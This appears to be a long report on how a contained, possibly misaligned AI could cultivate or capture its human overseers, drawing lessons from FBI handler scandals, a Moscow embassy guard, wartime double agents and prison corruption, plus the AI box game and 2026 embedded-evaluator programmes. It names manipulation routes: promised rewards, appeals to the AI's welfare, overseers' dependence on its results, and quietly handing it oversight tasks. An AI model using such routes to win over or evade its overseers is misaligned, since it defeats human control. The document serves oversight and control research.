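# Preventing a contained AI from winning over its human overseers: lessons from spy handlers and prison guards

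## How an overseer can be won over, and who oversees AI today

Companies that build advanced AI systems limit which computers those systems can reach, which tools they can use and what they can send out. When a task needs more access, a person often has to approve it. A *contained AI* is a system subject to these limits and approvals. An *overseer* is a person who talks to the system, monitors it, tests it or grants it permissions on behalf of an organisation. The arrangement is meant to work even if the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, but it works only while the overseers keep judging the system on the organisation's behalf.

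Spy agencies and prisons have faced a similar problem for much longer. An intelligence officer may meet the same secret informant for years, and a guard spends shift after shift with the same prisoners. In both jobs, one person controls something the other wants, and the two get to know each other. Sometimes the officer or guard starts working for the other side. Agencies wrote rules to prevent this, and auditors later checked whether staff followed them.

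### Cultivation and capture

*Cultivation* means building a relationship with someone over repeated contacts so that they later act in one's favour. *Capture* means that an overseer serves the interests of the party they oversee, knowingly or not. Cultivation often fails. Capture can also happen without anyone trying to cause it, because the system is pleasant to deal with or very good at its job. Overseers may therefore stop checking an AI properly even if it has never tried to influence anyone.

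Some of an AI's requests are reasonable, so an overseer who agrees to one has not necessarily been won over. A rough test is whether a competent colleague with the same evidence and no history with the system would make the same decision.

A single act of persuasion has to succeed within one conversation, through an argument, a lie or a threat, and the overseer can often defeat it by going home and thinking it over. A night's reflection doesn't undo cultivation, which changes how the overseer sees the other party. The request that matters may come months later and look routine. A technical break-out needs nobody's consent, because the system exploits a flaw in the software around it, and the remedy is better engineering. However, an overseer who has been won over may leave a known flaw open or dismiss the alarm that would have revealed the break-out.

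Overseers come to serve the party they oversee in three main ways. The most obvious is through personal gain. For example, a building inspector lets a contractor redo his kitchen at cost, then finds fewer faults on that contractor's sites. An AI could do an overseer's work for them or promise a reward later. These gains tend to leave traces that a colleague can look for, such as a payment or a sudden jump in the overseer's output.

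Caring about the other party leaves fewer traces. A teacher who has coached a struggling pupil all year may give the pupil the benefit of every doubt when marking the final exam. She has taken no bribe, would pass any background check, and would call her marking fair. In an extreme case, the FBI agent James Smith had a long affair with Katrina Leung, the source he handled. An overseer who came to believe that an AI suffers under its restrictions might loosen them with a clear conscience, as the teacher did with her marking.

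The third route is dependence on the other party's success. A loan officer who persuaded her bank to lend to a small manufacturer might recommend another loan when the firm misses its payments, because a default would go on her record. She can do this without liking the owner or taking money from him. A research manager whose best results all come from one model is in a similar position when a monitor flags that model's behaviour. Dependence is also the hardest route for an employer to police, because the employer usually wants the loan or the model to succeed too.

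*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes counterparts to all three inside an AI company: a promised reward, sincere advocacy for the AI's welfare, and a record of useful work that the AI cites when it asks for wider access.

### The AI box game

The best-known attempt to test whether talk alone can win over an overseer is a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, began it in 2002 after arguing with people who proposed to seal an advanced AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. He held that a mind far beyond the human level would talk its way out, and they replied that they could always say no. So he offered to play the AI, with the sceptic as "gatekeeper". He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and was to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they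 kept him in.

After the second game he wrote down a protocol. The players talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must stay engaged but may resist by any means, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The AI player may lie and may offer anything within the fiction, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, so getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape doesn't count. Neither player reveals what was said unless both agree.

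Few results of the AI-box experiment are public. The web page *AI-Box Experiment* lists five tests in the original series, three of them won by the AI player. Others have since written about their own games. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in after about four hours, having thought defeat impossible.

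If the reports are honest, they refute one specific claim, that no sensible person who has resolved to refuse could be talked round by text. Some people were, and by opponents of ordinary human ability. Even this much rests on trust. A reader of Datawitch's post pointed out that, without transcripts, nobody can rule out a private deal, or a gatekeeper who gave in to draw attention to AI risk. (Datawitch defended the secrecy on the ground that the conversation would have gone differently without it.)

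The results, which Yudkowsky himself called "strictly anecdotal evidence", can't be used to estimate a success rate. He played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. One commenter who had won easily as gatekeeper observed that people who do so have little reason to write it up. Several others were so sure of winning that they offered bets, in two cases staking $10,000 against $1,000. The gatekeeper also has little at stake in the game, knowing that nothing dangerous will get out. But the AI player is only human and has just one evening, whereas Datawitch asked readers to imagine facing the same pressure for an eight-hour shift every day.

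For the question of cultivation, the game's rules are more useful than its scores. Under these rules, the game tests a lone overseer in one sitting, without the ordinary protections. Yudkowsky's protocol excludes a committee, and the gatekeeper may not talk to friends during the game. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think can be told that the week has passed. One commenter on the "frustrating" game said that he would respond to a real AI by sleeping on it and consulting other smart people, which the game does not allow. Yudkowsky suggested versions with several gatekeepers, some of whom could report secret approaches to the others, and left them for other people to try.

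Datawitch's defeat comes closest to cultivation, because the opponent, known as Ra, was a housemate who knew Datawitch well. But another commenter easily beat a friend, so these two anecdotes don't show whether players are more likely to lose to someone who knows them well.

### Who does the overseeing in late 2026

One reader of Datawitch's post thought the game still mattered because people at AI companies read a model's output and decide whether it is safe to release, and many of them probably overrate their resistance to persuasion. These people are one of several groups of overseers, which differ in how much contact they have with the AI.

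Some staff review behaviour that automated monitors have flagged. They often read what a system did without talking to it, so they have little chance to form a relationship with it, though a reviewer who relies on the same model for other work may still be lenient. Testers have long conversations with models and try to provoke bad behaviour. Other staff decide whether a system gets a new tool, a password or a public release. They may have the most power over the system despite having the least direct contact with it, and they often rely on colleagues' accounts of it.

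Outside evaluators are the fourth group, and their role grew quickly in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its staff had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. In each case, METR visited to do a set task. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that visits shortly before release come too late. Its main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack originated much earlier in development.

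That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged continuing "employee-like access" for outside evaluators and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the first such arrangement on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six received company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners. The company cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

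OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models work covertly against their developers and whether anyone would notice, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will send staff to work on site for six weeks from early December, on the terms listed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

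This is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. Transluce states outright that its own access is not comparable. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and that Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During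 AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Either the company or the AI can win over an embedded evaluator, but the public argument has been almost entirely about the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The published safeguards also focus on the company. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

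Yet these evaluators also spend their days with the models. Transluce's team will read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The terms Transluce lists don't address evaluators who grow attached to a model or come to rely on it. That risk is probably small over six weeks, but it is larger for a permanently embedded team. Outsiders would struggle to notice if it happened, because they cannot see most of what the evaluators see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and state its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

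### Three countermeasures and the evidence on them

Spy agencies, prisons and banks have relied mainly on three measures. *Rotation* replaces the person in contact after a set time, or reassigns people at random. It targets the route through caring, since attachment takes time to form, and it lets a newcomer re-examine old decisions. *Dual handling*, known in business as the four-eyes principle, requires a second person at meetings, payments or decisions. It mainly blocks private gain, because a corrupt deal then requires the second person to keep quiet. *Vetting* checks a person's background, finances and loyalties before they get access, and again at intervals. It also mainly targets gain, by looking for debts and outside interests that make an offer attractive. These measures protect least well against dependence. Rotation can separate one loan officer from one borrower, but if the whole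 department needs the loan to be repaid on time, her successor and her co-signer have the same interest she did.

The direct way to test such measures would be to have overseers work for months, under different rules, with an AI that was trying to win them over, and count how many gave way. No published trial has done this, so the evidence has to come from several less direct sources. Case reports on officers and guards who were won over show in detail how the relationship turned and which warnings colleagues missed, but they cover only people who were caught, and nobody knows how many were not. Audits show whether an organisation followed its own rules, but not whether the rules work. Experiments can isolate the effect of one measure by assigning people to it at random, but they usually involve students or online volunteers, small sums and about an hour of contact. Field studies of loan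 officers or inspectors involve real careers and real money, but leave more doubt about what caused what. Only observation of deployed AI systems covers AI acting on people outside a laboratory, and most of those people are ordinary users with no training in oversight and no colleague checking their decisions.

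## Intelligence and police handlers captured by their sources

In intelligence and police work, a *source* is a person who secretly supplies information to an agency. US documents also call this person an asset, informant or confidential human source. The *handler* is the officer who meets and directs the source. Handlers have to win the trust of people who may be risking prison or death, so a large part of their job is cultivating sources, and a source can cultivate them in return.

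James J. Smith, an FBI agent in Los Angeles, handled Katrina Leung, a businesswoman with contacts in the Chinese government, for 18 years. After both were arrested in 2003, the FBI's director asked the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General to find out what had gone wrong. Investigators reviewed more than 300,000 pages of records, conducted over 100 interviews and questioned Smith at length. The FBI classified the full 236-page report, *Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006), but its unclassified summary follows the case almost year by year.

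### Smith and Leung

The FBI began investigating Leung in February 1981 over her contacts with people it was already watching. She had also managed an import-export company that the FBI suspected of passing American technology to China. An inexperienced agent closed the case that November without interviewing her. Smith reopened it in August 1982, found Leung forthcoming, and in December converted her from a suspect into a source. He obtained her immigration file, ran criminal checks and compared her information with what other sources had told the FBI. The Inspector General found nothing inadequate in this initial vetting.

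The affair began in August 1983, less than a year after the first interview. Smith said he had been confident that Leung would neither reveal it nor blackmail him, because she had as much to lose as he did. By 1984 the FBI wanted Chinese intelligence to recruit her so that she could report on it as a double agent. The bureau encouraged her to flaunt her contact with it, and the plan worked. She began travelling to China in June, and in August the FBI started paying her every month. Over the 18 years she received more than $1.7 million for services and expenses.

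For most of the 1980s the FBI had good reason to be pleased with Leung's reporting. A Chinese defector confirmed much of it, and the CIA praised it. China's president, Yang Shangkun, became her patron. Shortly after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, she came back from China with information about conditions inside the government, when almost none was getting out. Smith's reputation as a China expert rose with hers. The summary mentions no bribe, and he hardly needed one, because he was attached to Leung and his career depended partly on her.

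In June 1990 the FBI received a report that Leung had told Chinese officials about a secret technical operation that was still running and about parts of a highly classified counterintelligence programme. The headquarters official in charge of both asked Smith to explain. Smith replied that Leung could not have disclosed the programme, because he had not known about it himself. The official accepted this and never asked him about the technical operation.

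Ten months later the FBI learned that Leung was using an alias to talk to her Chinese handler and had passed on details of current investigations. At a headquarters meeting, an analyst advised keeping her because he thought the FBI was gaining far more than it gave away, but nobody had told him about the 1990 report or the full extent of the new disclosures. The managers let Smith deal with it. Nobody asked where Leung had got her information, and Smith conceded years later that it had all come from him.

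Smith confronted Leung. According to his notes, she admitted the disclosures and said that China had discovered her work for the FBI in 1990 and coerced her into cooperating. She refused to take a polygraph test. Smith told his superiors only that the matter was resolved. He told investigators that he had thought her too important to lose and believed he could regain her loyalty. He also admitted fearing that an inquiry would uncover the affair and end both the case and his career. He was more guarded with her for three or four months, and then their relationship returned to what it had been.

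A handler with something to hide cannot report his source without also reporting himself, so fear of exposure would have kept Smith on Leung's side even if he had stopped caring about her.

Two more warnings came in 1992. In March Smith took five days' leave to tour the United Kingdom, and Leung secretly joined him. His supervisor, who knew Leung, went to Los Angeles airport to surprise him on his return and saw Leung there, but told nobody. The supervisor later maintained that she had seen the two on different days, but customs records put them on the same flight. That year a source also reported that China had a double agent "working in the FBI", a woman called Katrina. A junior agent left the name out of the message to headquarters, which then sent Smith and an analyst to question the source. Smith's report acknowledged that the allegation concerned Leung, but he dismissed the source as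 a liar and a misogynist and argued that the story merely reflected his open and approved association with her. He could use this excuse because the FBI had wanted people to notice the association.

Smith became head of the China squad in 1996 and continued to handle Leung. He consulted her about investigations as if she were a member of the squad, including an espionage case that opened in October 1998. In spring 2000, the source behind that case reported that Leung worked for Chinese intelligence and had a source of her own inside the FBI. A section chief at headquarters, a former superior of Smith's in Los Angeles, immediately told Smith. In August, the head of counterintelligence decided that the allegations did not justify an investigation. Smith retired in November. The FBI began investigating Leung in May 2001 and discovered the affair soon after it got approval for special surveillance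 methods that December.

No court convicted Smith or Leung of espionage. Smith pleaded guilty in 2004 to making false statements and received three years' probation and a $10,000 fine. Prosecutors charged Leung with unauthorised copying of national defence information to harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation. They alleged that she took classified documents from Smith's briefcase but did not accuse her of sending them to China, according to CBS News' *FBI 'Double Agent' Charges Tossed*.

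Judge Florence-Marie Cooper dismissed the case against Leung in January 2005, ruling that Smith's plea agreement had deprived Leung of her main witness by forbidding him to share information with her or her lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* found that prosecutors had put the clause in deliberately and then misrepresented its purpose to the court. It also noted an e-mail in which Smith told former colleagues that he had had ample reason to trust Leung. That December Leung pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and filing a false tax return, and received probation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Statement of the United States Attorney on the Guilty Pleas* (2005) confirms that the government then dropped its appeal.

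The espionage allegations therefore never reached a jury. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported that the FBI had since substantially revised its oversight of sources, but it still wrote only that Leung had "allegedly" worked for China. Smith's side of the relationship is less in doubt, because he admitted sharing operational information with her.

### How each safeguard failed

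FBI rules required two agents to witness every payment to a source. In April 1990, two months before the first serious warning, headquarters gave Smith a waiver that let him pay Leung without a witness. He did not apply to renew it during the 1990s, and he usually paid her alone. In 1999 a superior noticed and told him to reapply. He got another blanket waiver, and nobody asked why he needed it.

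Smith was also supposed to bring an alternate agent when he questioned Leung. He often did not, and his managers in Los Angeles allowed this. A second agent at every meeting would have come to know Leung and could have compared her behaviour with Smith's reports. It is less clear that this agent would have spotted the affair, since Smith occasionally brought a witness to payments without the affair being discovered.

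Leung passed polygraph examinations in September 1984 and January 1986. Examiners asked whether she had hidden contacts with Chinese intelligence, given the FBI false information about her contacts, or told anyone that she was cooperating. The summary lists no question about Smith, although their affair had begun a year before the first test. If China turned her only in 1990, as she told Smith, both results may have been correct. The FBI relied on an old result and let Smith, her handler, decide when to repeat the test. He led his superiors to believe that she had taken one recently, and didn't tell them that she had refused one in 1991.

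Checks on Smith himself depended on his honesty. Every five years he filled in a form for a background reinvestigation, and he told the investigator that he was hiding nothing that anyone could use to pressure him. He later pleaded guilty to making this false statement. In 1984 he led the investigation of Richard Miller, an FBI agent who was having an affair with a Soviet agent. During that case a supervisor casually asked Smith whether he was in the same situation with Leung. Smith denied it, and the supervisor believed him.

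In summer 2000 Smith's superiors in Los Angeles suggested giving him a polygraph. Headquarters officials decided against it, saying they did not want to alert him to a possible investigation, although they already knew he had heard about the allegations. After he retired, the FBI could no longer compel him to take the test.

Supervisors had to review Leung's file with Smith at regular intervals, and in the early 1990s they did. They learned little from these reviews, because colleagues had filed the messages about the 1990 disclosures under different headings and put almost nothing in Leung's own file. The filing was little better in 1991, and there was no central record of adverse reports. The executive who took over supervision of Smith in 1996 did not read the file, and let Smith approve his own messages to headquarters.

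Most of these checks depended on Smith. He wrote the evaluations, decided whom to bring along, briefed new supervisors and answered the allegations against his source. The Inspector General believed proper follow-up in 1991 might have revealed the basic problem ten years before the FBI began to investigate. That seems right, because only a handful of people could have given Leung the details she disclosed. An investigator who asked how she had learned them would have had to start with Smith.

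### The supervisors left and the handler stayed

Between 1990 and 1996, four successive first-line supervisors at headquarters were responsible for Leung, and the China squad in Los Angeles had three supervisors. The Inspector General concluded that this turnover had left Smith as the only person in the FBI who understood the whole operation. In 1991, while Smith was acting head of the squad, he did not tell the incoming supervisor about the latest report against Leung. Leung provided so much reporting that several supervisors said they had no time to read it all, and they relied on Smith's account.

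The FBI left the handler in place and kept replacing the people who checked on him, so they always knew less than he did. An organisation could mistake this turnover for rotation. An AI company would make the same mistake if every year it reassigned the managers who approve a model's access, while one researcher kept working with the model and describing it to them.

The newcomers brought some fresh scepticism. A headquarters supervisor came to suspect that China had turned Leung against the FBI, and at the end of 1995 he asked an analyst to review her file. The analyst found that Leung had not taken a polygraph in ten years and drafted an order to test her within six months. By then the supervisor had changed jobs. His successor thought headquarters could not make a field office do something the rules did not specifically require, and changed the order to a suggestion, which Smith ignored.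 In late 2000, officials in the China section found the 1990 report and treated it as independent evidence against Leung, which helped start the investigation.

So turnover both led to the doubts and interrupted the person who was pursuing them. A written record helped limit that damage. The officials in 2000 could act on a ten-year-old report because it was still in the files, even though earlier supervisors had never seen it.

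Turnover was one of several reasons for the weak supervision. The China programme was short of staff, and in the 1990s headquarters had told its managers to say yes to field offices unless they had a specific reason to refuse. Several supervisors also deferred to a man who knew more than they did. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each reason contributed.

### A second agent and the same source

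In the late 1980s Leung also began a sporadic affair with William Cleveland, who supervised FBI work on China in San Francisco. Smith had introduced them because Leung could help Cleveland's office with an investigation and provide information about the Chinese consulate there. Colleagues described Cleveland as a very religious man whom everyone respected. Neither Smith nor anyone else in the FBI knew about the affair until the later investigation, after Cleveland had retired in 1993.

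Cleveland may not have been captured in the way Smith was. He said that Leung had started the relationship, that she had never tried to get information from him and that he had given her none. In 2002 he passed a polygraph in which he denied giving sensitive information to any foreign intelligence service. But he had a strong reason to avoid close inquiry into Leung.

This is a serious problem for dual handling. Cleveland would have looked like an excellent choice for the second person because he was senior, respected, experienced with China and based in another office. Yet the same source had formed a relationship with him too. The safeguard works better if the second person has had little independent contact with the source, which is difficult to arrange in a small field where all the specialists know one another. It may be even harder with an AI, because one system can talk to every member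 of a team at once.

### Connolly and Bulger

John Connolly, an FBI agent in Boston, took money from his sources, but the FBI also rewarded him well for keeping them. From 1975 he handled James "Whitey" Bulger and Stephen Flemmi, who informed on the Mafia, the FBI's top priority in organised crime. By 1979 the two men had taken control of the Winter Hill Gang. In 1984 Connolly told Bulger that one of two men found aboard a smuggling ship was cooperating with investigators. Bulger and Flemmi worked out that it was John McIntyre, a fisherman, and murdered him.

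McIntyre's family sued the government. In *McIntyre v. United States*, the judge, Lindsay (2006), held it liable, and an appeals court later upheld an award of $3.1 million, as the ABA Journal's *1st Circuit* reported. According to his findings, the FBI evaluated agents in substantial part on how well they developed informants. Connolly received one of the top two ratings in almost every review from 1978 to 1987, along with pay rises, awards and invitations to teach other agents. In 1987 an inspector criticised Connolly's supervisor, James Ring, for rating Connolly's informant work "superior" rather than "exceptional". Connolly became a supervisor in 1988.

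During the same years, Bulger and Flemmi gave Connolly more than $200,000 in cash and gifts. That figure comes from Flemmi, who had pleaded guilty to multiple murders, but Lindsay believed him. Lindsay found that Connolly had leaked the information about McIntyre out of greed and friendship, and also to help the FBI defeat the Mafia. The last motive, which fits how Connolly's superiors behaved, mattered legally because the government was liable only if he had acted at least partly in its service.

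In 1979, when prosecutors were preparing to charge the gang's leaders with fixing horse races, Connolly and his supervisor at the time, John Morris, persuaded the lead prosecutor to leave Bulger and Flemmi out. In 1984 the Drug Enforcement Administration told the FBI's Boston office that it was investigating the two men, but the office kept Bulger on as an informant. Ring and his superior testified that dropping him would have alerted him to the investigation. Lindsay did not believe them, because Bulger already knew about it and the office had sent headquarters a message saying how valuable he was. Ring wrote at the time that he did "not wish to know any of these details". The office had reason to protect Bulger and Flemmi even without a bribe, because its most important cases depended on them.

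Colleagues saw warning signs. Ring told Connolly that informants were not friends, twice reprimanded him for meeting informants at his own home, and discovered that he was not recording every contact. Staff joked that he was beginning to look like the gangsters he investigated and called him "Cannoli". Even Bulger worried that Connolly's spending was too conspicuous, especially after he bought a flashy boat. In 1982 another informant, Brian Halloran, told agents that Bulger and Flemmi had a "pipeline" into the Boston office. The agent who interviewed him and a senior manager thought the allegation was too vague to investigate.

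Having supervisors meet informants did not help either, because in Boston the supervisors became part of the relationship they were supposed to check. FBI guidance from 1981 suggested that supervisors meet informants periodically to check that handlers were following policy. Connolly's supervisors Morris and Ring, along with several other agents, joined him at dinners with Bulger and Flemmi, and the guests sometimes exchanged gifts. Wolf (1999), in *United States v. Salemme*, found no record of the gifts and only one report of anything discussed at the dinners. The timing of the dinners suggested that they often celebrated successes, such as the bugging of the Mafia's Boston headquarters. (An appeals court later reversed his ruling on the legal force of the FBI's promises to Flemmi.) Prosecutors also alleged that Connolly had passed bribes from the two informants to Morris, according to Lipez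 (2003), in *United States v. John J. Connolly, Jr*.

Bulger and Flemmi refused to work with any other handler. When Connolly retired in 1990, the FBI immediately closed them both as informants. A human source can block the rotation of handlers this way, because replacing the handler then means losing the information. An AI system cannot refuse to meet a new overseer. It could perform worse for new overseers, but an organisation could at least measure that.

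Connolly stayed loyal to Bulger after retiring from the FBI. Friends still at the bureau told him about the coming indictments, and in December 1994 he had a warning passed to Bulger, who fled. Police did not catch Bulger until June 2011, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's opinion in Bulger's own case. A federal jury convicted Connolly of racketeering, obstruction of justice and making false statements, and Lipez and his fellow judges upheld his 121-month sentence.

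The federal jury acquitted Connolly on the allegations that his leaks had led to killings, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005). Lindsay's contrary finding about McIntyre came from a civil trial, which requires less proof, and concerned a different victim. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted Connolly of second-degree murder for the death of another victim, John Callahan. The case prompted much of a later review of the rules on sources, but the same office's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019) found that the FBI was still breaking the rules for long-term sources.

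### Lonetree in Moscow

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was a guard rather than a handler, serving in the Marine detachment at the US embassy in Moscow. The rules forbade relationships with Soviet citizens, but in 1985 he became involved with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked for the embassy. She introduced him to a man she called her Uncle Sasha, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Lonetree gave Sasha information about the embassy and its staff, and accepted money.

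Lonetree loved Seina, but someone else asked him for secrets. A colleague who saw only his meetings with Seina might have reported a forbidden romance without seeing any espionage. That report would have been enough, because the ban applied whether or not anyone could prove that Seina was working for the KGB. Such a rule forbids some harmless relationships, but it does not require colleagues to judge the other person's intentions.

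The Marine Corps moved Lonetree to Vienna in 1986 in a routine rotation. Sasha met him there, and Lonetree continued to supply information. Their relationship had never depended on official meetings, so the rotation did not end it. Smith's trip with Leung and Connolly's warning to Bulger also took place outside the official channel. For an AI overseer, the equivalent would be a private account with the same model, which they could keep using after their employer moved them to other work.

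No safeguard caught Lonetree, who confessed to the CIA's chief in Vienna at a Christmas party in December 1986. A court-martial convicted him of espionage the following year and sentenced him to 30 years. The authorities later reduced the sentence, and he left prison in 1996. An agency could reasonably want more people to come forward as he did, and earlier, but a heavy sentence after a voluntary confession gives them little encouragement. Smith kept silent in 1991 for a similar reason, since he expected the truth to end his career.

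### Masterman's German officers

MI5, the British security service, caught or recruited nearly all of the German spies in wartime Britain and used many of them to send false reports to Germany. The German officers who ran these spies had no love affair or bribe to hide. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that coordinated what the spies reported. He wrote an official account in 1945 and published it in 1972 as *The Double-Cross System*.

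Masterman thought the German officers' own interests helped protect the deception. An officer's standing depended on having agents in Britain who appeared to be doing well. If he reported that one of them was under British control, he lost the agent and drew attention to his earlier misjudgement, so for him a doubtful agent was better than none. He could defend such an agent sincerely, because he had a strong motive to believe the evidence in the agent's favour.

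One British experiment showed how much evidence the Germans could overlook. Masterman's colleagues deliberately ran an agent so badly that the Germans ought to have realised he was under British control. They hoped the Germans would then take the other agents' better work as proof that they were genuine. The plan failed because the Germans kept trusting the badly run agent.

Masterman was describing his opponents' motives from the outside, and he had a success to celebrate. But British codebreakers were reading German intelligence messages, so he knew more than an enemy usually would about how the Germans reacted to the reports. His explanation may also be incomplete, since some German officers may have been careless or overworked, or may have had no reliable way to check the reports.

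Much of the contact was by letter and radio, and the Germans could become committed to an agent's success without spending time with him or even liking him. This case therefore resembles the situation of an overseer who exchanges only text with an AI more closely than the other three do. An investigator applying rules that screen for gifts, romances or unexplained wealth might have found nothing wrong with these officers. Someone outside the section, whose career did not depend on the agents, could have provided a more useful check by comparing the agents' reports with events.

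### Limits of the case evidence

Each of these relationships could easily have stayed hidden. Another source identified Leung, and Lonetree confessed. The extent of Connolly's dealings emerged in court after Flemmi was arrested and argued that the FBI had promised to protect him. The German officers' mistakes became public because the British wrote about them. If careful people are better at avoiding discovery, the known cases will make captured handlers seem more reckless than they usually are.

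Nobody has counted the handlers who met difficult sources for years and stayed loyal. Lindsay noted that the Boston division alone had some 250 to 300 informants at any time in the early 1980s, so Connolly's two were a tiny share. Without knowing what happened in the other relationships, researchers cannot calculate the risk per year of contact. The same gap makes it hard to judge particular safeguards. If many loyal agents also held waivers from the two-agent rule, Smith's waiver was a missed opportunity to catch him but only a weak sign that anything was wrong.

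The closest thing to a count of captured handlers comes from reviews that the FBI began after Smith's arrest. By December 2005 it had examined several dozen sources on China, starting with the longest-running and most problematic. According to the Inspector General, reviewers recommended closing fewer than 10 percent of them because of doubts about control or reliability. This suggests that serious trouble was uncommon even among the sources who caused the most concern. But the figure is for unsuitable sources, whose handlers may have been loyal, and the reviews could have missed captured handlers, as earlier reviews had missed Smith.

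Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who already knew about the affair could pick out a meeting, an airport encounter and an edited message from 300,000 pages. The officials who first handled the warnings had other urgent cases and were dealing with a source the CIA valued. They were also used to informants accusing one another, and nobody has published how many similar accusations against other sources turned out to be false. By August 2001, a special squad whose members had all passed polygraphs was investigating Leung because of these allegations. Even this squad reported that month that an espionage relationship between her and an FBI employee was "unlikely".

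## Prison staff corrupted by prisoners

Unlike spy handlers, who are supposed to get close to their sources, prison officers have orders to keep their distance from prisoners. Prisoners depend on officers for almost everything, yet they still win some of them over. The American sociologist Gresham Sykes thought the job itself was largely the cause.

### How a guard's authority erodes

*The Society of Captives* (Sykes, 1958) describes a maximum-security prison in New Jersey whose guards formally had almost total power. They could search a man, lock him in his cell, report him for punishment and call for armed help. But their daily work was to get many men to wash, eat, work and return to their cells on time. Force was poorly suited to this because the prisoners outnumbered the guards, who could not physically move a whole cellblock through its daily routine.

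Sykes found the other means of control nearly as weak. Prisoners felt no duty to obey. Punishment added little to what they already endured, and could even raise a man's standing with the others. Prisoners got the main privileges, such as mail, visits and recreation, when they arrived, so a guard could threaten to take them away but had almost nothing to offer for good behaviour. His superiors judged him by how smoothly his block ran. He needed the prisoners' cooperation to look competent, and all he could offer in return was to overlook some rule-breaking.

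According to Sykes, this pressure corrupted a guard's authority in three ways. The first was friendship, because guards spent their days close to prisoners and often shared their resentment of the people in charge. The second was an exchange of favours, in which the guard ignored small offences and prisoners kept the block quiet in return. He might also hope that prisoners would remember his leniency if they ever took hostages. The third was default, in which the guard let trusted prisoners do minor chores for him, such as paperwork or handing out mail, until they were running things he was supposed to control. A guard who later tried to enforce the rules more strictly faced angry prisoners who knew what he had let pass.

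Sykes studied one prison in the 1950s and explained what he saw there, but he didn't measure how often it happened. Still, his argument implies that even guards who are neither weak nor greedy can be corrupted if their employer judges them by results that prisoners can withhold. An AI company that judges a team by what it gets out of a model creates some of the same pressure. Default may be the easiest of the three kinds of corruption to fall into, since an overseer can hand over part of the job without liking the model or owing it anything, for example by letting it summarise its own activity logs.

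A later experiment suggests that guards' control depends heavily on their willingness to use their authority. For *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Reicher and Haslam (2006) randomly divided men into guards and prisoners in a purpose-built institution for eight days. The guards never came to identify with their role and were reluctant to impose themselves, and the prisoners overcame them within days, without any long friendship or bribe. The study, made with the BBC, used a single group of volunteers who had no careers to protect, so it can't show how professional officers behave.

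### Joyce Mitchell and the tailor shop

On the night of June 5, 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. They cut holes in the back walls of their cells and made their way through the pipes and tunnels below to a manhole outside. It was the first escape in the prison's 150-year history, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, questioned more than 170 witnesses and published her report a year later. Two employees had helped the prisoners, who had won them over in quite different ways.

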